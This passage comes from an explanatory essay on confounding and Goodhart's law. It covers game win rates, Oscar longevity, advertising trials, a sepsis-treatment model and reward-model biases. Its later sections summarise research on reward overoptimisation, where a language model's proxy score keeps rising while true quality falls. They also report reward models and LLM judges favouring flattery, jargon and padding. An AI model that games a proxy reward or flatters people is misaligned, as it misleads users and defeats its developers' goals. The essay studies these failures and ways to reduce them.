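where η is the smallest possible error and a higher k means a lighter tail. If η is 1, k is 3 and the threshold is 100, the average goal among the selected cases is about 0.0001. If k is 4, it is about one in a million. A lighter tail therefore makes the outcome worse in this example, whereas with independent errors heavier tails do more damage. How the error relates to the goal can matter as much as how large it gets.

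All these models treat optimisation as selection and show what happens to the goal when we keep only the cases in which the proxy exceeds a threshold. None of the failures is causal by Garrabrant's test, because nobody intervenes to raise the proxy. Selecting games with the item raised the win rate, but selecting on a proxy with badly behaved errors can reduce the goal almost to its minimum, so a system could avoid every causal failure and still do great harm.

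### How much of the damage is causal

When Garrabrant first proposed the four mechanisms, he doubted that causal failures mattered much for AI and wrote that he could not think of a good AI example. He thought that most AI systems did not act in environments where the problem would arise, and that those that did could easily avoid it. He also found most of his human examples silly, such as eating caviar to become rich.

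People avoid the caviar mistake because they already know why rich people eat caviar. A program that ranks thousands of actions by win rate has no such information about why an action goes with winning, unless its developers supply it or the program can experiment. Li and colleagues' lava worlds are an AI example, though an artificial one, in which a route looked safe because the record left out the wind. Manheim is also less dismissive than Garrabrant. His *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats causality as a further challenge, on top of regressional and extremal problems that designers can address in advance.

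Even a proxy with a real causal effect on the goal can fail. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story in which officials judged Soviet factories by the number of nails they made, and the factories produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the nails depended on their number, size and strength. Making more nails of the same size and strength would have increased that value, so the number of nails was not just a symptom of some hidden cause. The proxy failed because it left out size and strength, which the factories could sacrifice to make more nails. Removing all confounding from the estimated effect of making more nails would not have prevented this.

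Many researchers who train language models worry mainly about this effect of optimising an imperfect score. Developers train a reward model on human or automatic judgements to score outputs, then optimise for its score. In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explained that the company trains such models because qualities like helpfulness and accuracy are costly for people to check, and warned against optimising their scores too much.

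In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned proxy. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised a language model against these proxies. The gold score rose at first, but with enough optimisation it fell while the proxy score kept rising. Optimising against proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores, which suggests that part of the problem was statistical error that shrinks with more data.

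*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern outside language models. Across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often reduced performance on the true objective. This is good evidence that strong optimisation can do harm, but a rise and then a fall in performance doesn't identify the mechanism.

Gao and colleagues describe a possible causal failure in which informative answers are both longer and better. The proxy might learn to reward length, and optimisation would then produce longer answers that are no better. The researchers expect this failure would look much like a regressional one in their experiments, so their curves can't show how much of the decline comes from each.

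The answer-length example also fits awkwardly with Garrabrant's test. If informative answers tend to be longer, then picking the longest answers from the same pool should yield more informative ones, and quality should rise. Length would become useless as a proxy only if something, such as training that rewards length, made answers longer without making them more informative, or if the new answers came from a model whose long answers are no more informative than its short ones. Researchers could check for a causal failure by lengthening answers without adding information and comparing how the proxy and gold scores change.

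## Does adjusting for recorded context and timing recover the causal value?

The four views of confounding disagree about whether the record contains whatever drove people's choices, whether learned reward scores fail because of confounding, and whether a system can correct a biased estimate by acting and measuring again. The first disagreement is the easiest to test. If a record contains everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, the adjustment formula gives the causal value. Researchers can therefore compare adjusted estimates with randomised experiments, and they have both for some video games and many advertising campaigns.

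### Items in League of Legends

Many real items are like the invented one that players buy when they are ahead. In League of Legends, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a character, called a champion, and spends gold on items that make it stronger. Many players use win rates to choose among the roughly two hundred items.

Jalovaara (2024), in *Win probability estimation for strategic decision-making in esports*, explains why these win rates mislead. Players buy some items only to secure a win when they are already ahead, which inflates those items' win rates, and buy others as a last resort, which deflates theirs. A widely recommended item can also have a lower win rate because players buy it even in matches where it doesn't fit.

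Jalovaara's alternative is the average win probability added, a measure that analysts already use in baseball and other sports. It takes three steps:

1. Train a model to estimate the chance of winning, w, from the state of the match.
2. For each purchase, calculate w(z) − w(x), where x is the state when the player buys the item and z is the state when the player sells or upgrades it. If the player keeps the item, z is the last recorded state of the match.
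3. Average these differences over all purchases of the item.

The model is a neural network that Jalovaara trained on 350,000 ranked matches. Its inputs include the time, the destroyed buildings, the players' average rank, and each player's position, level, gold, kills and deaths. In 50,000 other matches, it predicted the winner correctly from 75.9% of the recorded states. Its probabilities were also close to the actual win rates. When Jalovaara sorted the predictions into 20 groups, the typical difference between a group's average prediction and its share of wins was 0.9 percentage points.

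He then applied the method to Shen, a champion he knows well, and to the first item of the most powerful class ("legendary") that Shen's player buys. These are the results for the four most popular items:

| Item | Purchases | Chance of winning at purchase | Win rate | Win probability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic Hydra | 2,189 | 51.4% | 51.9% | +1.5 points |
| Heartsteel | 1,411 | 53.7% | 54.2% | +0.7 points |
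| Sunfire Aegis | 3,004 | 50.5% | 49.1% | −0.5 points |
| Hollow Radiance | 1,602 | 52.8% | 51.3% | −0.8 points |

Heartsteel has the highest win rate, but its buyers were already further ahead than buyers of the other items when they bought it. Titanic Hydra's buyers started from a lower chance of winning and gained more, so Jalovaara ranks it first. Hollow Radiance has a higher win rate than Sunfire Aegis but comes last for the same reason.

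Titanic Hydra's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. Its buyers' final estimated chance of winning averaged 52.9%, but they won only 51.9% of their matches. If we subtract the starting chance from the actual win rate instead of the final estimate, Titanic Hydra and Heartsteel both add about 0.5 points. With a perfectly calibrated model and enough matches, the two calculations would agree. Jalovaara gives no margins of error, and with samples of this size, random variation alone typically moves a win rate by about 1 point.

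The results for smaller groups are even less certain. Against opponents who deal magic damage, more than half of the players bought Hollow Radiance, which came last again. Sunfire Aegis added 1.75 points, although it protects against physical damage. This figure comes from only 213 purchases, so the item's win rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Jalovaara calls these results tentative and suggests that players bought Sunfire Aegis when they were winning and the rest of the opposing team dealt mostly physical damage. If so, the choice of item depended partly on the other opponents' champions, which his model doesn't include.

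### What win probability added leaves out

Jalovaara shows that with unlimited data from nearly identical states, the average approaches

P(win | x, a) − P(win | x)

where a is the purchase. Both terms are ordinary conditional probabilities, with no do(a) in either, so they give the item's effect only if the buyers and the other players in that state were otherwise alike.

Even then, the measure understates the effect, because the comparison group includes the buyers. In the invented example, buyers who were ahead won 75% of their games, compared with 76% for all players who were ahead, and buyers who were behind won 20%, compared with 24.5% for all players who were behind. Averaged over the 900 purchases, the item's win probability added is −1.4 points. Unlike the raw comparison, this has the correct sign, but the item actually lowers the chance of winning by 5 points. If everybody bought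 an item in a given state, it would score zero there however good it was.

Player skill is the most obvious gap in the League of Legends model. Its only direct measure of skill is the average rank of all the players in the match. Jalovaara cites a model by Do and colleagues that predicted 75.1% of winners before the match began, largely from each player's experience with the chosen champion. His own model predicted only 55.8% in the first four minutes. The two figures come from different sets of matches, but the difference suggests that his model lacks important information about the players. Gold and kills reflect some of their skill as the match goes on. But an experienced Shen player may choose Titanic Hydra more often and also play the rest of the match better, and the method would attribute some of that better play to the item.

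### Characters and cards

Players choose their characters before the match starts, so the state of the match cannot confound the effect of that choice on winning, but skill and teammates still can. *Causal Inference & Heroes of the Storm Win Rates*, a 2018 essay on a similar team game, gives the extreme case of a character that would win often, whatever its abilities, because the best player in the world almost always chooses it.

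*Causal Inference & Heroes of the Storm Win Rates* (2018) adjusts for such influences with a regression on 50,000 games. The regression predicts each result from the characters on the team, both teams' average skill ratings and the map. The three strongest characters after adjustment were Li Li, Lucio and Probius. The game's developer weakened five of the top six in its next update, which the essay treats as some evidence for the method.

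The adjusted and raw win rates were positively correlated, and the author takes this as a sign that confounding did not distort the raw rates too much. This is weak evidence, because both estimates leave out individual skill and could share the same error. Despite the correlation, characters who support their teammates all did better after adjustment, by about 0.2 on the regression's scale, or roughly 5 percentage points in an even match, so players who relied on raw win rates would have underrated the whole group.

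Card games in which players draft their decks have the same problem. The website 17Lands publishes win rates for individual cards, and *Using Win Rate Data* warns that people often misread or oversimplify them. For example, a card that only fits into strong decks will win often even if it contributes little. If skilled players recognise a card as good and beginners overlook it, the skill of the people who draft it will raise its win rate.

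### When causes run both ways

Adjustment is harder for actions that happen throughout a match. In Dota 2, another five-against-five game, killing opponents helps a team win, but being ahead also makes it easier to kill opponents. Both effects can occur within the same minute, so adjusting for the state of the match at the start of that minute cannot separate them. Economists call the resulting error simultaneity bias.

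Christiansen, Gensby and Weber (2019), in *Resolving Simultaneity Bias*, addressed this with instrumental variables (a random discount on an item would be one). They also used a control function, a related technique that estimates the part of the action the instrument does not explain and adds it to the model as a separate variable. Liang (2022), in *Finding the causal effect of picking Slark*, reports that the usual estimates overvalued some actions and undervalued others, and that the corrected estimates predicted results more accurately.

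*Deployment of Causal Effect Estimation in Live Games of Dota 2* (Christiansen et al., 2022) describes an application that uses the corrected estimates to show players their chance of winning and the value of kills and damage to towers. In a double-blind test, users rated its advice about four points higher on a ten-point scale than advice based on the usual estimates. These ratings don't show that the corrected estimates measure causal value, since people can prefer advice that doesn't help them win. Better predictions don't show it either, because a model can predict well from an action that merely accompanies winning. A direct test would compare the estimates with games in which something other than the players' judgement determined their actions.

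### Checks against randomly assigned heroes

One Dota 2 game mode provides such a test for the choice of character, or hero, because it assigns heroes at random. In *Causal inference in DotA 2 when estimated through randomized data*, Avgousti used 16,633 of these games to estimate the effects of 122 heroes. Fellow students at Delft University of Technology tried to estimate the effects of particular heroes without full randomisation, so their results can be compared with Avgousti's. These are student projects, and each hero appears in only about 1,400 of the random games, so small effects are uncertain.

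van der Maas (2022), in *Validating the win-rate of heroes in Dota 2 using instrumental variable estimation*, used a mode in which each player chooses from three random heroes. Being offered a hero makes a player much more likely to choose it, and chance determines the offer. For Viper, an easy hero to play, the public win rate was 49.0% and the adjusted one 48.7%, so confounding seemed to matter little. For Meepo, a very difficult hero, the public win rate was 53.7% and the adjusted one 47.2%. When the game assigned Meepo at random, Avgousti's method put the disadvantage at around 12 percentage points.

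The instrument therefore moved Meepo's estimate in the right direction but left it far from the randomised result. Van der Maas suspects that experience with Meepo violated the method's assumptions, because experienced players choose the hero more often. Another explanation is that the estimates describe different players. An instrument of this kind measures the effect on players who take Meepo when offered him, and they probably play him better than players assigned him at random. A hero who needs expert control can be a reasonable choice for an expert but a terrible one for the average player. To advise a particular player, a system needs the effect for players like her, which neither the public win rate nor the random games provide.

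Liang studied the hero Slark with front-door adjustment, which follows an action's effect through an intermediate step. The method needs no record of the confounders, but it assumes that the whole effect passes through that step. Liang used the opponents' purchase of Hurricane Pike, an item players often buy in response to Slark, as the intermediate step. Opponents bought it in 20.5% of games with Slark and 18.3% of games without him. A team's estimated chance of winning was 40.9% if its opponents had the item and 52.1% if they did not. Multiplying the differences, 2.2 and 11.2 percentage points, gives an estimate that choosing Slark lowers a team's chance of winning by about 0.25 points.

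A software package produced four more estimates from the same diagram, one a gain of 1.0 point and the other three gains of 19.6 points. Avgousti's random games showed a loss of 1.1 points. The raw win rate of 48.0%, 2 points below even, was closer to this randomised result than four of the five adjusted estimates, and about as close as the fifth. Liang acknowledges that Slark can affect a game in many other ways, such as by killing opponents, so the main assumption was false.

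Front-door adjustment can work when its assumption is more plausible. Liang cites research by Bellemare and Bloem on rice production in Mali and on decisions under price risk, in which front-door estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the benchmarks. The Slark data covered about 121,000 matches, but a large sample could not correct for a wrong causal diagram.

Ordinary adjustment seems to have made more difference for Pudge, another Dota 2 hero. Toksoy, in *Discovering the effect of hero choice on the outcome*, found that adjusting for confounders changed the estimated effect by about 5 percentage points, leaving it near zero (−0.28 points). The players' skill rating mattered most, which makes its near-absence from the League of Legends model more worrying.

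### Do Oscar winners live longer?

Timing bias should be easier to correct than other kinds of confounding, because the date of an event is often recorded, while a confounder such as skill is difficult to measure. A long dispute about film stars shows how much of the bias this correction can remove.

In 2001, Redelmeier and Singh reported that Academy Award-winning actors and actresses lived 3.9 years longer than performers of the same sex and similar age who had appeared in the same films but were never nominated. Most of their analyses counted the years before the award as years lived by a winner. As with the Nobel laureates, performers had to survive those years to become winners.

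In *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?*, Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley (2006) reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data. They counted each performer as a non-winner until the first win, and compared winners only with performers who were alive at the same age. The advantage fell to 0.7 years (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.6) over performers who were never nominated and 1.0 year (−0.2 to 2.0) over nominees who never won. Neither difference was statistically significant.

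The fall from 3.9 years to 0.7 exaggerates the correction, because the original figure was a difference in life expectancy, while the new one included only the years that winners had lived by 2001, when many were still alive. Death rates allow a fairer comparison. In the updated data, winners' estimated death rate was 26% below that of never-nominated performers with the original method and 15% below with the corrected one.

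Sylvestre and colleagues also measured the bias by giving out imaginary awards. They drew a random age for each nominee's first win, using the real waiting times between nomination and award. Many performers died before their imaginary win, and those who did win could not have benefited from it. Under the original method, the imaginary winners still appeared to live 0.8 years longer. In a similar simulation with performers who were never nominated, the apparent advantage was 1.7 years, with a 13% lower death rate. The corrected method showed no effect.

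These simulations explain the whole change in the estimated death rates. With the original method, winners had 0.74 times the death rate of performers who were never nominated. The imaginary awards alone produced a ratio of 0.87. Dividing 0.74 by 0.87 gives 0.85, which matches the corrected estimate. For nominees, dividing 0.77 by 0.94 gives 0.82, which also matches the corrected estimate.

Removing the timing bias did not end the dispute. Global News' *Do Oscar winners live longer than nominees?* mentions a further analysis in 2011 that found no strong evidence of an effect. But Redelmeier and Singh (2022), in *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, studied 2,111 performers with nearly two more decades of follow-up, this time updating each performer's status from year to year. They found a 5.1-year difference in life expectancy (confidence interval 3.0 to 7.2).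 The winners' death rate was about 29% lower than that of performers who were never nominated, which is within the range that Sylvestre and colleagues had not ruled out.

Even if the difference in survival is real, the award may not have caused it. Healthier performers may have more energy for demanding roles and longer careers in which to win. Redelmeier and Singh allow for this only partly, and they report an association. The record included the date of each award, which could be used to correct the timing bias, but it did not include performers' health before they won.

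Adjusting for dates cannot separate the effects of two changes that happen at the same time. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) examines a rule change in professional Counter-Strike that shortened each half of a match from 15 rounds to 12, just as the game moved to a new engine. Starting a half on the counter-terrorist side had been worth about one extra round, but that advantage disappeared after the transition. Match results also became a poorer guide to which team was stronger, though the paper does not attribute this to the shorter format. Adjustment would require matches with the old engine and the new length, or the new engine and the old length, and the study has neither. The harmless gesture at the second checkpoint posed the same problem, since no run passed the checkpoint without it.

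### Facebook's advertising trials

Advertising provides the largest check of adjustment against experiments. Advertisers want to know an advert's lift, the percentage by which it increases purchases or another outcome. People who see an advert differ from those who don't, because the platform selects whom to show it to. In a randomised trial, Facebook withholds the advert from a random group of users. Researchers can then leave that group out, estimate the lift from the remaining users by adjustment, and compare the result with the trial's.

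Slides by Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) describe an early set of 15 trials, each with 2 million to 150 million users. The resulting paper, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), reported that observational methods often failed to reproduce the experimental results, even with extensive data on users' characteristics and behaviour.

Those fifteen trials might have been unusual, and newer methods might have done better. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) repeated the comparison with 663 trials and more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. One of its two methods grouped users by their predicted probability of seeing the advert and compared outcomes within each group. The other, double machine learning, predicted both exposure and outcome from the features, then measured the relationship between the parts of each that the features did not predict.

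The errors were larger than the effects. Gordon and colleagues separated outcomes by how close they were to a purchase, from early steps such as viewing a page to late ones such as buying:

| Outcome | Median lift in the trials | Median error of the adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 28% | 115 points |
| Intermediate | 19% | 107 points |
| Late | 6% | 62 points |

An advertiser who relied on adjustment could easily have concluded that a nearly useless campaign had doubled its results. The trials were large, so sampling error probably doesn't explain this. The thousands of features described the users, but the auctions that decide which advert each user sees also depended on other information, such as the competing adverts at that moment. Gordon and colleagues conclude that observational methods may not work until platforms record this auction-specific information.

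This result casts doubt on the hope that a sufficiently detailed record will remove confounding. The platform's software chose who saw each advert, so its engineers could in principle fix the problem by recording every input to that choice. Nobody can do the same for a doctor or a game player. The number of recorded variables matters less than whether they include the ones that drove the choice. Adjusting for 5,000 features was not enough to remove the confounding from the advertising data, even though a single date removed the timing bias from the Oscar study.

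### The AI Clinician

Doctors' choices are the harder case, and mistakes about them do more harm. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a program that learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 dose combinations, with a new decision every four hours. They calculated which choices led to the best survival. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses that the program recommended.

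That comparison can favour a useless policy. Suppose the dose of a drug has no effect on mortality. Half of the patients are mildly ill, receive a low dose and have a 10% risk of dying. The other half are severely ill, receive a high dose and have a 40% risk. A program that always recommends the low dose will agree with the doctors only about the mildly ill patients. Mortality will therefore be 10% where the doctors' choice matched the recommendation and 40% where it did not, even though giving everyone the low dose would not change mortality.

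Komorowski and colleagues also used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from data produced by an old one. Their method was a version of inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would choose. Over a long sequence of decisions, few patients' treatment stays close to the policy. If doctors had a 50% chance of matching a fixed policy at each of 18 decisions, only about one patient in 262,000 would have received the policy's treatment every time. The estimate then depends on a handful of patients, or on many whose treatment only roughly matched the policy.

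Gottesman and colleagues warned about both problems in the same year, in a critique of how researchers evaluate learned treatment policies. They added that the results can depend on how researchers summarise a patient's history. Two patients assigned to the same one of the 750 states can still differ in ways a doctor at the bedside would notice. If the doctor gives the sicker patient more vasopressor, the drug will look more dangerous than it is, as aspirin did in the doctors' records. Weighting doesn't correct this, because the weights come from the same incomplete description of the patients. Only a trial in which some doctors followed the program's advice and others did not could have shown whether the advice saved lives.

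### How adjustment can make an estimate worse

Adjusting for some variables, which economists call bad controls, introduces an error that was not there before. Adjusting for everything that can be recorded is therefore not a reliable way to fix these failures.

Some recorded context is a consequence of the action, such as the mid-game state when players buy an item early in the game. The League of Legends study may contain a subtler example. Players assemble most legendary items from two or three cheaper components, which already make the champion stronger, but Jalovaara starts measuring when the player completes the item. Suppose the components raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, and the finished item raises it to 54%. The method would attribute 1 percentage point to the item, although the decision to build it was worth 4. The smaller figure is correct for a player who already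 has the components and is deciding whether to finish the item, but not for one who is deciding which item to build, which is the decision the study is meant to inform.

Another kind of bad control is a common effect of the action and of something else that influences the outcome. A player's rank can be one. Suppose half of all players have fast reflexes and half have slow ones. Independently of this, half of each group habitually buy a certain item. A slow player without the item wins 40% of games against a standard opponent. Fast reflexes add 15 percentage points, and the item adds 10. The game puts players with both advantages in the top rank, players with one in the middle rank and players with neither in the bottom rank:

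| Player | Rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, with the item | Top | 65% |
| Fast, without the item | Middle | 55% |
| Slow, with the item | Middle | 50% |
| Slow, without the item | Bottom | 40% |

The raw win rates are 57.5% with the item and 47.5% without it, so the simple comparison gives the correct effect of 10 percentage points. An analyst who adjusts for rank can compare buyers with non-buyers only in the middle rank, because no other rank contains both. There, buyers win 50% and non-buyers 55%, so the item appears to lower the win rate by 5 points. The non-buyers in the middle rank must have fast reflexes, or they would not have reached it.

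Analysts often try to avoid bad controls by adjusting only for variables set before the action. For an early purchase, this rule would exclude the mid-game state but allow rank, which the game sets before the match begins. Rank still depends on the player's purchases in earlier matches, which reflect the same habit as the new purchase.

In real data, rank may well be a confounder too, because better players know which items are good. Leaving rank out would then attribute some of the effect of their skill to the item, while including it could make the item look worse than it is. An analyst can't tell from the record which error is larger. In the invented example, an analyst who could measure reflexes would adjust for them instead of rank and find that the item adds 10 points for both fast and slow players.

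## Are the faults of language-model reward scores a case of confounding?

Reward models often give higher scores to a language model's longer or more flattering answers. Many researchers describe these faults in causal terms, but confounding explains only some of them. They can tell which faults it explains by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest the same.

### How a reward model learns from choices

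Raters see a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and choose the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of

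−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The choices between answers are observational data about length, tone and agreement, because nobody assigned these features at random. A language model may write a longer answer because the question is harder or because there is more to report, so long and short answers differ in many other ways.

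Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. If developers assigned these texts to raters at random, the share of raters who chose the first answer would have a causal meaning for that pair. But a reward model also has to score texts that nobody has rated, so it has to learn which features of the text the raters responded to, and the choices alone may not show which features those were.

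### Three reasons why longer answers score higher

Suppose a reward model gives longer answers higher scores on average. Careful answers may tend to be both longer and better, and the score may follow their quality. Or raters may prefer length itself, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough, and the model may have learned that preference correctly. The model may also use length as a shortcut, because length is easy to detect and predicts the recorded choices about as well as quality does.

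An experimenter can separate these explanations by padding an answer with words that add nothing, then comparing it with the original:

| Explanation | Do raters prefer the padded answer? | Does its score rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality makes answers longer and better liked | No | No |
| Raters reward length | Yes | Yes |
| The model uses length as a shortcut | No | Yes |

Only the first explanation is confounding in the strict sense, because quality causes both length and approval. In that case, an analyst who concluded from the correlation that the model rewards length would repeat the physician's mistake about aspirin. If raters reward length, length does affect their approval, and the problem is that approval is a poor measure of what the developers want. In the shortcut case, length affects the model's score but not the raters' approval.

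The explanations can combine, because the correlation behind a shortcut often comes from confounding in the raters' choices. Quality may also depend on something that can't be judged from the text alone, such as whether a quoted figure is correct, which a rater can look up. A reward model without this information may use length as a clue to it. Padding would then raise the score for the same reason that the item's win rate was too high when the mid-game state was missing from the record.

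The data can separate quality from length if the better answer is sometimes the shorter one, as an invented example shows. Every pair contains a careful answer and a careless one, and raters choose the careful one 90% of the time, whatever its length. The careful answer is longer in 80% of pairs, so raters choose the longer answer in 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), although length doesn't influence them. A reward model with length as its only input would score the longer answer 1.05 higher, which corresponds to a 74% chance of being chosen. With enough data, a model with both features as inputs would learn to add 2.2 for care and 0 for length, because the careful answer wins just as often when it is shorter.

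If the careful answer were longer in every pair, the fit would depend only on the sum of the leads for care and length. A lead of 2.2 for care alone, 2.2 for length alone, or 1.1 for each would match the recorded choices equally well. But these would give a padded answer a 50%, 90% or 75% chance, respectively, of beating the original. More pairs of the same kind could not show which is right, because none would contain a careful answer shorter than the careless one it is paired with. This is the positivity problem from the checkpoint example.

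Researchers disagree about whether more data would help. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call errors from such correlations irreducible. That is true if the correlation is perfect or the text lacks the necessary information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard a strong but imperfect correlation as a statistical problem that unlimited data could solve. In the invented example, unlimited data would include enough pairs in which the careful answer is shorter, 20% of the total, to separate the effect of care from that of length.

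A limited sample can still cause serious errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated choices from a reward that weighted these qualities one quarter and three quarters, respectively. They then tested the trained models on pairs where the two qualities were negatively correlated. When the qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, accuracy was 69.3% on pairs like those in training and 64.5% on the negatively correlated pairs. When their training correlation was 0.9, accuracy fell to 67.6% and 57.8%. A test only on pairs like those in training would hardly have revealed the problem. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 in the full data set.

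### What happens when only one feature changes

Changing only one feature of a text is hard. A researcher can ask a language model to make a gloomy answer cheerful and change nothing else, but the rewrite will often differ in other ways. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this by rewriting each answer twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and comparing the scores of the two rewrites. Suppose a cheerful tone adds 0.5 to a score and correcting typos adds 0.3. If rewriting a gloomy answer to be cheerful also corrected its typos, the score would rise by 0.8. Making the answer gloomy again would leave the typos corrected, so the scores of the two rewrites would differ by 0.5, the effect of tone alone.

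The method is unbiased if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. Reber and colleagues report that its results for leading reward models differ substantially from those of comparing average scores. Some of a feature's apparent effect on the reward score is therefore due to confounding in the data that analysts use to test the model.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare reward models' choices with people's. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions per feature and three raters per pair of answers. The four reward models were all trained on the same public preference dataset. On average, their choices conflicted with the raters' majority in 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

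The features fit different explanations:

- **Lists** seem to reflect the raters' real taste. The reward models gave the list version a higher score in 89.5% of pairs, and raters liked lists about as often. The two conflicted in only about 15% of pairs.
- **Jargon and vagueness** look like shortcuts. The reward models favoured both much more than raters did, and conflicted with them in over half of the pairs. In a sample of the training data, raters had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer contained it, so even a slight imbalance may be enough to produce a strong bias.
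- **Flattery** depended on the type of model. The reward models chose flattering versions about as often as raters did, though not always in the same pairs. Three general language models that the researchers used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for raters.

For length, the reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, also with substantial conflict. But the rewrites did not isolate length completely. In the paper's sample pair, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so a rater who preferred the long one could have been rewarding the extra information. The sample flattery is also very heavy, and raters might respond differently to subtle agreement.

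For jargon and vagueness at least, the correlation between the feature and the reward scores is not purely confounded, because the scores rose when the researchers changed the feature. Confounding may still explain why the feature was correlated with approval in the training data.

### Penalising the link between a score and a feature

Wang and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that an answer's score would stay the same if a feature such as length had been different and everything unrelated to it had not. Checking this directly would require edited answers. They use a consequence of it instead, which is that under their causal diagram an invariant score must be statistically independent of the feature. Their method sorts answers into groups by length and adds a penalty to the training objective:

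total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × Σ MMD(scores in group m, scores in group m′)

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The unconditional version compares all answers across groups. The conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen answers, and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

To test the method on flattery, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

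A likely reason for the difference is that answers with the phrase were correct more often in the training data as a whole, but not among the chosen answers. A perfect score, which would depend only on correctness, would satisfy the conditional penalty but not the unconditional one, because it would be higher on average for answers with the phrase.

The same problem arises whenever quality and length share a cause. In the invented example, 80% of the longer answers are careful, compared with 20% of the shorter ones. A score that measured care perfectly and ignored length would still be higher on average for long answers, and the unconditional penalty would make it less accurate. The conditional penalty would distort it less, because among chosen answers 97% of the longer ones and 69% of the shorter ones are careful, a gap of 28 points instead of 60. Wang and colleagues diagram the bias as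 a direct influence of the feature on the rater's choice. This is the case where raters reward length, so this causal remedy does not fit strict confounding well.

Their tests on customer reviews show both large gains and losses. The training data linked positive reviews to one concept, such as food or music, and the models had to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table averages three concepts for each source. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the size of the shift in predictions associated with mentioning it:

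| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Amazon | Accuracy | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% |
| Amazon | Bias | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

On IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty removed two thirds of the bias but lowered accuracy by 16 points. On Amazon shoe reviews, the unconditional penalty reduced the bias without improving accuracy. Neither penalty was consistently better, so a developer would need a test set free of the bias to know which to choose.

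The penalty also requires the developer to name the feature in advance. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by splitting the numbers a language model uses to represent an answer into two parts. The score depends only on the first part, which they call causal. They train a second predictor to guess the raters' choices from the other part, and they train the representation to make this predictor fail. Further terms in the training objective limit how much information each part holds and require the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

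On maths problems similar to its training data, the factored model ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reward model. On other maths problem sets, the figures were 85.6% and 83.0%. The gains in dialogue were similar in size. But the factored model did worse than the ordinary one on MATH, one of the two familiar problem sets (58.4% against 60.2%). Language models trained against the factored score reached 74.0% accuracy on familiar problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained against the ordinary score.

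The factored score also varied less with solution length. Its average scores for different length groups had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, a design that separates length from quality. The other reward models in the main comparison gave longer maths solutions lower scores, so length bias can go in either direction. Comparing length groups gives weaker evidence than a padding test because solutions of different lengths often belong to different problems, and the Bradley–Terry formula does not determine how scores compare across prompts.

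A test with a planted phrase is more convincing, because the researchers added the phrase themselves. It appeared in 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones during training, but in 30% of both during testing. On familiar dialogue data, the ordinary model's accuracy fell 11.4 points to 59.2% compared with the same test without the phrase, while the factored model's fell only 1.7 points to 70.6%.

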